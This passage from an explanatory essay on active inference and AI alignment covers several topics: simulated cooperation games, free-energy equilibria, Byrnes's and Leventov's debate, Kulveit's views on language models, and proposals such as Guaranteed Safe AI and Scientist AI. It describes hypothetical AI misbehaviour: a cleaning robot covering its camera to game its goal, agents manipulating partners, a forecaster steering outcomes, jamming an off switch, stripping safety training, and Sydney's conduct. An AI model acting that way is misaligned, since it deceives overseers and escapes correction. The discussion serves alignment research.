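| λ = 0.6, learning about the partner | 95% |

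Better prediction did not increase mutual cooperation for agents that gave their partner's points no weight. It helped a little near the threshold, where learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% when an agent with λ = 0.4 faced a more generous partner. This agrees with Da Costa and colleagues' warning that modelling another agent is separate from being benevolent towards it.

The generous agents were also easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with λ = 0.6 got nothing while its partner got 5 points a round. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, because at this weight it values cooperating more than defecting whatever the partner does. Cooperating is worth 3 if the partner cooperates and also 3 if it defects (0.6 × 5), while defecting is worth 2 if the partner cooperates and 1 if it defects.

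Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ, an agent's concern for its partner, depend on how much concern the partner shows, but they have not implemented this. The rule would protect agents that trade with one another, but it would be bad for a care robot, because a confused or ungrateful patient would get less care. They also point out that an agent with little concern could use a good model of its partner to manipulate it, and their exploited agents show how this can happen.

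The simulation leaves out the hardest part of the proposal, which is discovering what a partner values. Its agents don't have to do this because both partners calculate from the same table of points. Researchers also set λ by hand, so it is a written preference like C. The agents have a C, but a separate module chooses their actions from the points, so an auditor could not explain those actions by reading C, and a user could not change them by editing it.

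Another result supports Armstrong and Mindermann. Agents that valued their partner's losses defected together in 100% of rounds, and purely selfish agents did so in 99.9%, so someone watching this game could not tell malice from indifference.

### Shared models and free-energy equilibria

Alignment may also be possible without explicit models of other minds. *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, a 2023 post by Roman Leventov, argues that goals matter less than the models that produce them. If people and AI systems shared methods of reasoning (including ethics), science and knowledge of the facts, they should in principle make the same predictions and plans.

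The commenter winstonne objected that an agent and its exact copy would still compete if there were only enough resources for one of them, and Leventov accepted the point. This is a stronger counterexample than the two cleaning robots with opposite preferences, because these agents share everything, including their preferences (C). For example, two robots that each prefer a full battery will compete for a single charger.

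Da Costa and colleagues also describe alignment without any modelling of other minds. Gut bacteria, for example, are generally aligned with their host, although they presumably have no theory of its mind. The researchers suggest looking for forms of interaction in which every member of a group maximises its own well-being, which they call free-energy equilibria. They cite numerical studies in which populations come to share one model and one set of preferences, possibly only over evolutionary time. They say these studies still need to be extended to the agents their proposal is about, namely empathetic agents and agents that learn their own preferences.

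The concept comes from *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), which extends game theory to agents with limited rationality. Each agent minimises the divergence between its beliefs about the future and its preferences. In game theory, a group is in equilibrium when no member can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The framework also covers agents whose models of the world are wrong, which makes it useful for studying how people interact with AI systems, including language models. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit, one of the researchers, compares the initial training of language models to an edge case of active inference.

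An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. If the patient's forecasts count as preferences, the patient who expects pain and the robot that withholds the painkiller are in equilibrium. The patient's forecast is right and the robot's risk is zero, so neither has a reason to change.

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a less artificial example. Suppose each player's preferences are proportional to exp(points) and each chooses its probability of cooperating to minimise its own divergence. A player who expects the other to cooperate with probability p then cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(1 + p)). In equilibrium, both probabilities are about 0.23 and each player averages 1.63 points. If the players instead minimised the sum of their divergences, each would cooperate 69% of the time and average 2.60 points.

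Hyland and colleagues use this contrast between equilibrium and joint minimisation to study cooperation. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024), simulated agents that played games against one another did not necessarily minimise the group's expected free energy. Agents that each minimise their own free energy therefore can't be relied on to do what is best for everyone.

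Hyland and colleagues extend mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. In the example, a penalty of 2.5 points for each defection would raise cooperation in equilibrium from 23% to 69%, the same as under joint minimisation. The machine doesn't need to know what anyone privately wants, but somebody must choose the penalty and be able to enforce it on a machine that may prefer to avoid it.

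## How have alignment researchers responded?

Outside the active inference literature, few alignment researchers have written about the claim that these agents are explainable and aligned by design. The existing debate is mostly about the theory behind the claim, and centres on a post by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist. He published it in early 2023, a few months before Albarracin and colleagues made their case for explainability. Jan Kulveit, who leads an alignment research group in Prague, has discussed active inference as a model of people and of language models. Other researchers have proposed systems that also rest on explicit models of the world, but not in response to the claim. Most alignment researchers study large neural networks and have little occasion to assess a hand-written model, so the shortage of responses isn't evidence against the claim.

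### Byrnes's objections

In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes begins by accepting that the human cortex, working with the thalamus, predicts sensory input and corrects its model when a prediction fails. Someone who expects a falling ball to bounce, and sees that it doesn't, will expect no bounce the next time. Byrnes also accepts that the cortex interprets its input by something like Bayesian inference, and that a person's intended movements are part of the model. These claims are about one part of the brain and could turn out to be false. Byrnes objects to the free energy principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate.

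Byrnes argues that because the free energy principle is a tautology, anything that follows from it also follows from its premises, roughly that a thing holds together and keeps itself within certain bounds. A tautology can still be useful. Noether's theorem, which links every symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, is a tautology in the same sense, but anyone who tries to prove from scratch that a molecule drifting alone in space keeps its angular momentum ends up proving the theorem along the way. But Byrnes has yet to see a claim about how the brain computes that was harder to explain without the principle.

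Byrnes argues that the free energy principle does not imply that agents learn, although writers in the field often say that an agent learns a model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. He imagines an organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings. The principle applies to this organism even though it has nothing to learn and no machinery for learning, so the claim that agents learn must be a separate hypothesis.

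Byrnes also doubts that the active inference description helps people think. In one example, a metal coil in a thermostat switches on a heater, and proponents would say that the device "predicts" a constant temperature. Byrnes then considers two thermostats, set to 18°C and 21°C, that control one heater. If the heater runs only when both call for heat, the room stays near 18°C. If either can start the heater, the room stays near 21°C. These answers are immediate if one thinks of the device as a feedback control system. To get them from the "prediction", one would first have to work out what the combined device predicts, and the easiest way to do that is to work out when the heater runs. Byrnes says the same of an imaginary lizard whose brain runs a textbook reinforcement learning algorithm to keep its temperature steady.

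Byrnes's rule is to describe a system by the algorithm it runs. The hand-built cleaning robot's program computes expected free energy, so this argument doesn't count against calling the robot an active inference agent. It does count against the universal descriptions under which almost any system is one.

The most important objection for machines is that this literature uses "prediction" to mean both forecasts and goals. A weather-forecasting supercomputer predicts in the ordinary sense, because its operators correct the model when the forecast is wrong. The June 2026 revision of *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* adds that a real forecaster doesn't "cheat" by making the forecast come true. The cleaning robot cheats in this sense when it covers its lens.

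Learning also differs between the two cases. After each camera reading, the robot can tell what its forecast should have been. After it cleans, it cannot observe what would have happened if it had stayed idle, so it needs a different method to improve its choices. In December 2024 Byrnes added that people can want something without expecting it, and vice versa. Byrnes considers this common-sense fact incompatible with the foundation of active inference and has found no reply that makes sense.

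In practice, engineers who build these agents by hand largely agree with Byrnes, who says in the comments on the post that the cure for wishful thinking is to keep desires and beliefs apart and update them in different ways. The cleaning robot keeps its beliefs and preferences in separate arrays, and after a reading of "mess seen" it would put the probability of dirt at 0.99. If it treated its wish as a belief and started out 90% sure that the room was clean, it would put that probability at 0.68. The agent that learned C by counting made the opposite mistake and came to want whatever it usually saw. Designers get better robots by following Byrnes's advice than by taking literally the slogan that goals are predictions.

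### Leventov's reply and the comments

Roman Leventov, who also argued that shared models matter more than shared goals, responded in March 2023 with *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. Leventov grants that some of the objections are valid but doesn't consider any of the valid ones strong. The main defence is that a framework is supposed to be general. Nobody knew then whether the first very capable AI would be a reinforcement learning agent, a transformer or a swarm, and a theory that covers all of them gives safety researchers a common vocabulary. Leventov says that perception and action may well be separate algorithms, but they work inside one body, and people perceive in order to act. Similarly, engineers who train two neural networks against each other study both the individual networks and the pair.

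Leventov concedes that the free energy principle, in its recent form, deals only with beliefs about the present, so it is not by itself a theory of agency. Active inference adds two assumptions: that the agent has beliefs about the future, which serve as its goals, and that it chooses actions to minimise expected free energy with respect to them. Leventov agrees that much of the literature "papers over" this step, and prefers to say that the principle inspired active inference rather than implied it. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley had reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics.

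Leventov's own main worry is contextuality, which arises when no single probability distribution fits all of a system's beliefs. Suppose someone asks an agent any two of three yes-or-no questions, and it always answers one yes and the other no. Three yes-or-no answers can't all differ from one another, so no joint distribution over the three could produce this behaviour. Leventov thinks most cognitive systems have this problem and calls active inference "already doomed" as a general theory of agency, though still useful, as Newtonian mechanics is. The cleaning robot has a joint distribution because a designer wrote one, but if Leventov is right about people, an agent that tries to learn its owner's generative model may be trying to learn something the owner doesn't have.

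In the comments on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes asked for an example of something the principle covers that is not an active inference agent. Leventov thinks calling a thermostat an active inference agent is unhelpful but not incorrect, since it is a simple special case, so a thermostat is not such an example.

The commenters also disagreed about experimental evidence for the theory. Leventov cited a 2022 experiment by Kagan and colleagues, who connected neurons in a dish to a game like Pong and reported signs of learning within five minutes. Regular electrical signals served as favourable feedback and random ones as unfavourable. Byrnes doubts that the neurons learned to play at all and suspects selective reporting, although a critical paper that Byrnes linked disputes only the experimenters' use of words such as "sentience". Byrnes also argues that the result wouldn't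 support the theory even if it were sound. The experiment is supposed to show that neurons avoid unpredictable input, but proponents answer the dark-room objection by defining surprise relative to the organism's model, which is different from plain unpredictability.

Another defender of the principle, whom a later commenter seems to identify as Jeff Beck, admitted that it adds very little to reinforcement learning in practice, because its proponents "are really not interested in designing better agents" and want to explain how minds arise from matter. The same defender made the most concrete safety proposal in the exchange. An engineer would record people's actions in some area and the outcomes, and treat the joint distribution of the two as acceptable, if not ideal. An agent would learn to reproduce that distribution by minimising the free energy of the expected future. To get better results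 without drastic measures, the engineer would then shift the preferred outcomes slightly, leave the distribution of actions unchanged and train a second agent.

The cleaning robot example shows why this could help. Suppose human cleaners in a dirty room clean it 80% of the time, leave it dirty 19.9% of the time and cover the camera 0.1% of the time. A robot that also has to stay close to these frequencies chooses each action with probability proportional to the human frequency times exp(−risk).

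| | Clean | Do nothing | Cover the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cleaners | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% |
| Robot that scores outcomes only | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| Robot that also keeps to human actions | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |

The last robot cleans more often than people do and almost never covers its lens, even though it has no rule about lenses. Penalizing unusual actions protects against sensor tampering better than adding outcomes to C one at a time. But the protection doesn't depend on active inference, since a designer could add the same penalty to an ordinary reward planner.

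Byrnes favours AI that keeps to human norms but doubts that this recipe would produce it. Many human actions are invisible, such as deciding what to think about. Visible ones are hard to classify, because a recording may not show whether someone moved an arm on purpose or the wind moved it, or whether someone was covering a lens or wiping it. Byrnes adds that the outcomes people would want from very capable AI, such as new inventions, have never happened, so there is no human frequency for the AI to copy. These objections are weaker for a household robot than for a machine that does research.

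### Kulveit on people and language models

Kulveit is more sympathetic. In a 2024 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Kulveit hopes for something like a "physics of intelligent systems" and thinks alignment would be easier with one than with rules of thumb. Kulveit sees active inference as a candidate and compares its state to that of quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when researchers disagreed about which formulations were equivalent. Kulveit is unsure whether Friston goes too far in extending active inference to all living things.

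Kulveit does not think that the theory supplies goals. A system that only minimised its prediction errors would explore a little and then make its surroundings more predictable. Evolution prevents this with fixed predictions, such as a normal body temperature. The genome has room for only a few of these, which can make an animal look for food but can't determine a person's career, and learning builds the rest on top of them. Someone who has learned to expect to wear a jacket on a cold day will pick one up before going out, so an ordinary belief comes to work as a goal. An auditor who read only the fixed predictions would therefore miss most of the creature's goals.

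The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asks why a brain that predicts a hand holding a cup doesn't satisfy the prediction by looking at a photograph of that scene. Kulveit answers that a still picture wouldn't fit the rest of the brain's model. A good enough illusion can work, though. When people watch someone stroke a rubber hand while their own hidden hand is stroked in time with it, they start to react as if the rubber hand were theirs. Kulveit suspects that people would fall into such traps more often if convincing illusions were easier to make. On this view, people are protected mainly by the difficulty of faking everything they sense, and a robot with one camera has much less protection because it could cover the lens.

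Kulveit also expects a brain that uses the same machinery for perception and action to confuse its wishes with its expectations, and thinks this explains many known biases. Byrnes wants to engineer out this confusion, so the two give designers similar advice even though they disagree about the theory of the brain.

Kulveit uses active inference mainly to warn about language models. *Predictive Minds*, which Kulveit co-wrote in December 2023, explains that initial training is only an edge case of active inference because the model perceives text but can't act. Once people use the model, its words change the world, and some of the results end up in the training data of later models. This feedback is slow and imprecise, but as it gets faster, Kulveit expects the system to behave more like an agent that pulls the world towards its predictions. Some researchers had hoped to base safety on language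 models only predicting or simulating, but Kulveit argues that this condition is unstable.

A faster loop should also give a system a better idea of what it is. Kulveit compares this to finding yourself on hundreds of security camera screens, where the quickest way is to wave a hand and see which figure moves. The system likewise learns which part of the world it is by acting and seeing the result.

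The later training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant resembles adding preferences (C) after the model has learned everything else. Kulveit thinks such preferences are shallower than a person's, because a person's fixed predictions shape learning from birth. Filan points out that people can remove a large model's safety training for less than $100. If the comparison holds, the timing of C matters as well as its content, although nobody has tested whether a C present from the start is harder to undo.

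Active inference also leaves open what a system should do when its instructions conflict. Kulveit's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which told a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft had asked for an engaging chatbot and the journalist was looking for a story, so the model arguably did what at least one of them wanted. Kulveit knows of no formal account of which ways of combining people's wishes are acceptable, and doesn't think we can leave the problem to future AI assistants.

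Agreement between preferences isn't enough. Members of a cult want what the cult wants, so comparing their preferences with the cult's would reveal no problem, even though the members have lost much of their ability to act for themselves. Kulveit thinks mathematics close to active inference is a promising place to look for a better theory, but says "I would not claim we are there yet".

### Other plans that rely on explicit models

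Several alignment researchers agree with the proponents that a system with an explicit model is easier to trust. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose proving that an AI system stays within stated limits. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which they describe in the abstract as "trustworthy and safe by design". Byrnes works on the built-in motives of AI that would learn the way a brain does.

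| Plan | What people can inspect | Where the goal is | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference by design | Beliefs, predictions and preferences | In C, inside the agent | Large learned models, and other people's preferences |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | A world model, a safety specification and a proof | Limits on behaviour are in the specification, outside the agent | An accurate world model and a usable definition of harm |
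| Scientist AI | Theories of the world and their probabilities | The system is meant to have none | Inference at scale, and keeping goals from emerging |
| Byrnes's programme | A reward function and a learning algorithm | In innate drives, which learning builds on | Which drives lead to good motives |

In Guaranteed Safe AI, a world model mathematically describes the effects of a system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. A human-written active inference model could serve as the world model, but C is not a safety specification.

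A specification sets a limit that nothing else can outweigh, whereas an entry in C is only one influence on a choice that also depends on the other scores and a random draw. The cautious version of the cleaning robot shows the difference. Its C gave a broken vase a probability of 0.001, but it breaks the vase in about 2.2% of cleanings, because at precision 1 it picks the fast method 44% of the time even though it prefers the slow one. A verifier with a limit of one breakage in a thousand cleanings would reject this robot.

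The proof is reliable only if the world model is accurate. Suppose that in the model slow cleaning never breaks the vase, but in reality it does so 1% of the time. The robot's proof of safety would be correct given the model, yet if it cleaned every day it would have a 97% chance of breaking the vase within a year. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the accuracy of the world model as a research problem. They rank possible world models by the assurance they give, from a black-box simulator, to models that human experts have fully audited, to models proven to follow from physical laws. They rank specifications in a similar way. The British research agency ARIA launched a £59 million programme under Dalrymple in 2024 to develop the approach.

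Bengio and colleagues think the danger comes from agency, so they keep the equivalents of A, B and D and drop C. Their system would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a component that answers questions by weighing those theories. If asked about the vase, it would estimate the chance that fast cleaning breaks it, without preferring either outcome. It would have no reason of its own to jam an off switch. It could also act as a guardrail for another AI by blocking actions whose estimated chance of causing harm is too high.

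People would still have to define harm and choose the threshold. Suppose the system gives a 90% probability to a theory on which fast cleaning breaks the vase 1% of the time, and 10% to a theory on which it does so 30% of the time. The weighted average risk is 3.9%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow fast cleaning. A more cautious rule would use the worst theory that is still plausible, and would block fast cleaning. Bengio and colleagues studied rules of this kind in 2024, but their guarantees assume that harm has already been defined.

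Kulveit's argument about feedback is a challenge to this plan. Suppose the owner asks how many hours of cleaning the house will get this week, and then tends to follow the forecast. If the system learns from its accuracy, it has an incentive to give whichever number is easiest to make true. It would then in effect have a goal, although nobody wrote a C. Bengio and colleagues anticipate the problem and discuss training methods that would keep the system's answers from depending on their effects on the world. Whether those methods work in a very capable system is an empirical question that can't be settled by reading the design.

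Byrnes keeps the goals and tries to choose them well. In *My AGI safety research*, a review dated 4 December, Byrnes (2026) restates a concern unchanged since 2019. Byrnes believes that human intelligence comes from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which is different from language models and more powerful. Many researchers would dispute the comparison with language models, but the plan matters only if somebody builds AI that uses such an algorithm.

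In the comments on the free energy post, Byrnes says the source code of one such system would contain a reward function, a component that estimates future reward, and a world model. Anyone could read the reward function, but the system's eventual goals would depend on how that function interacted with everything the system learned. A reader of the code would therefore face the same problem as an auditor who finds a preference of 0.9 for state 14.

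Byrnes has therefore studied the drives that make people care about one another, such as compassion and the wish to follow norms. *My AGI safety research*, the December 2025 review, reports large gains in understanding how these drives might work in the brain. Byrnes spent 2025 trying to turn that knowledge into a method for aligning machines. The review says that Byrnes is "still in the waist-deep mud" at the end of the year and offers two plans that it calls sketchy. The 2026 review opens with a joke in which a reliably beneficial way to reduce AI risk is a mythical animal.
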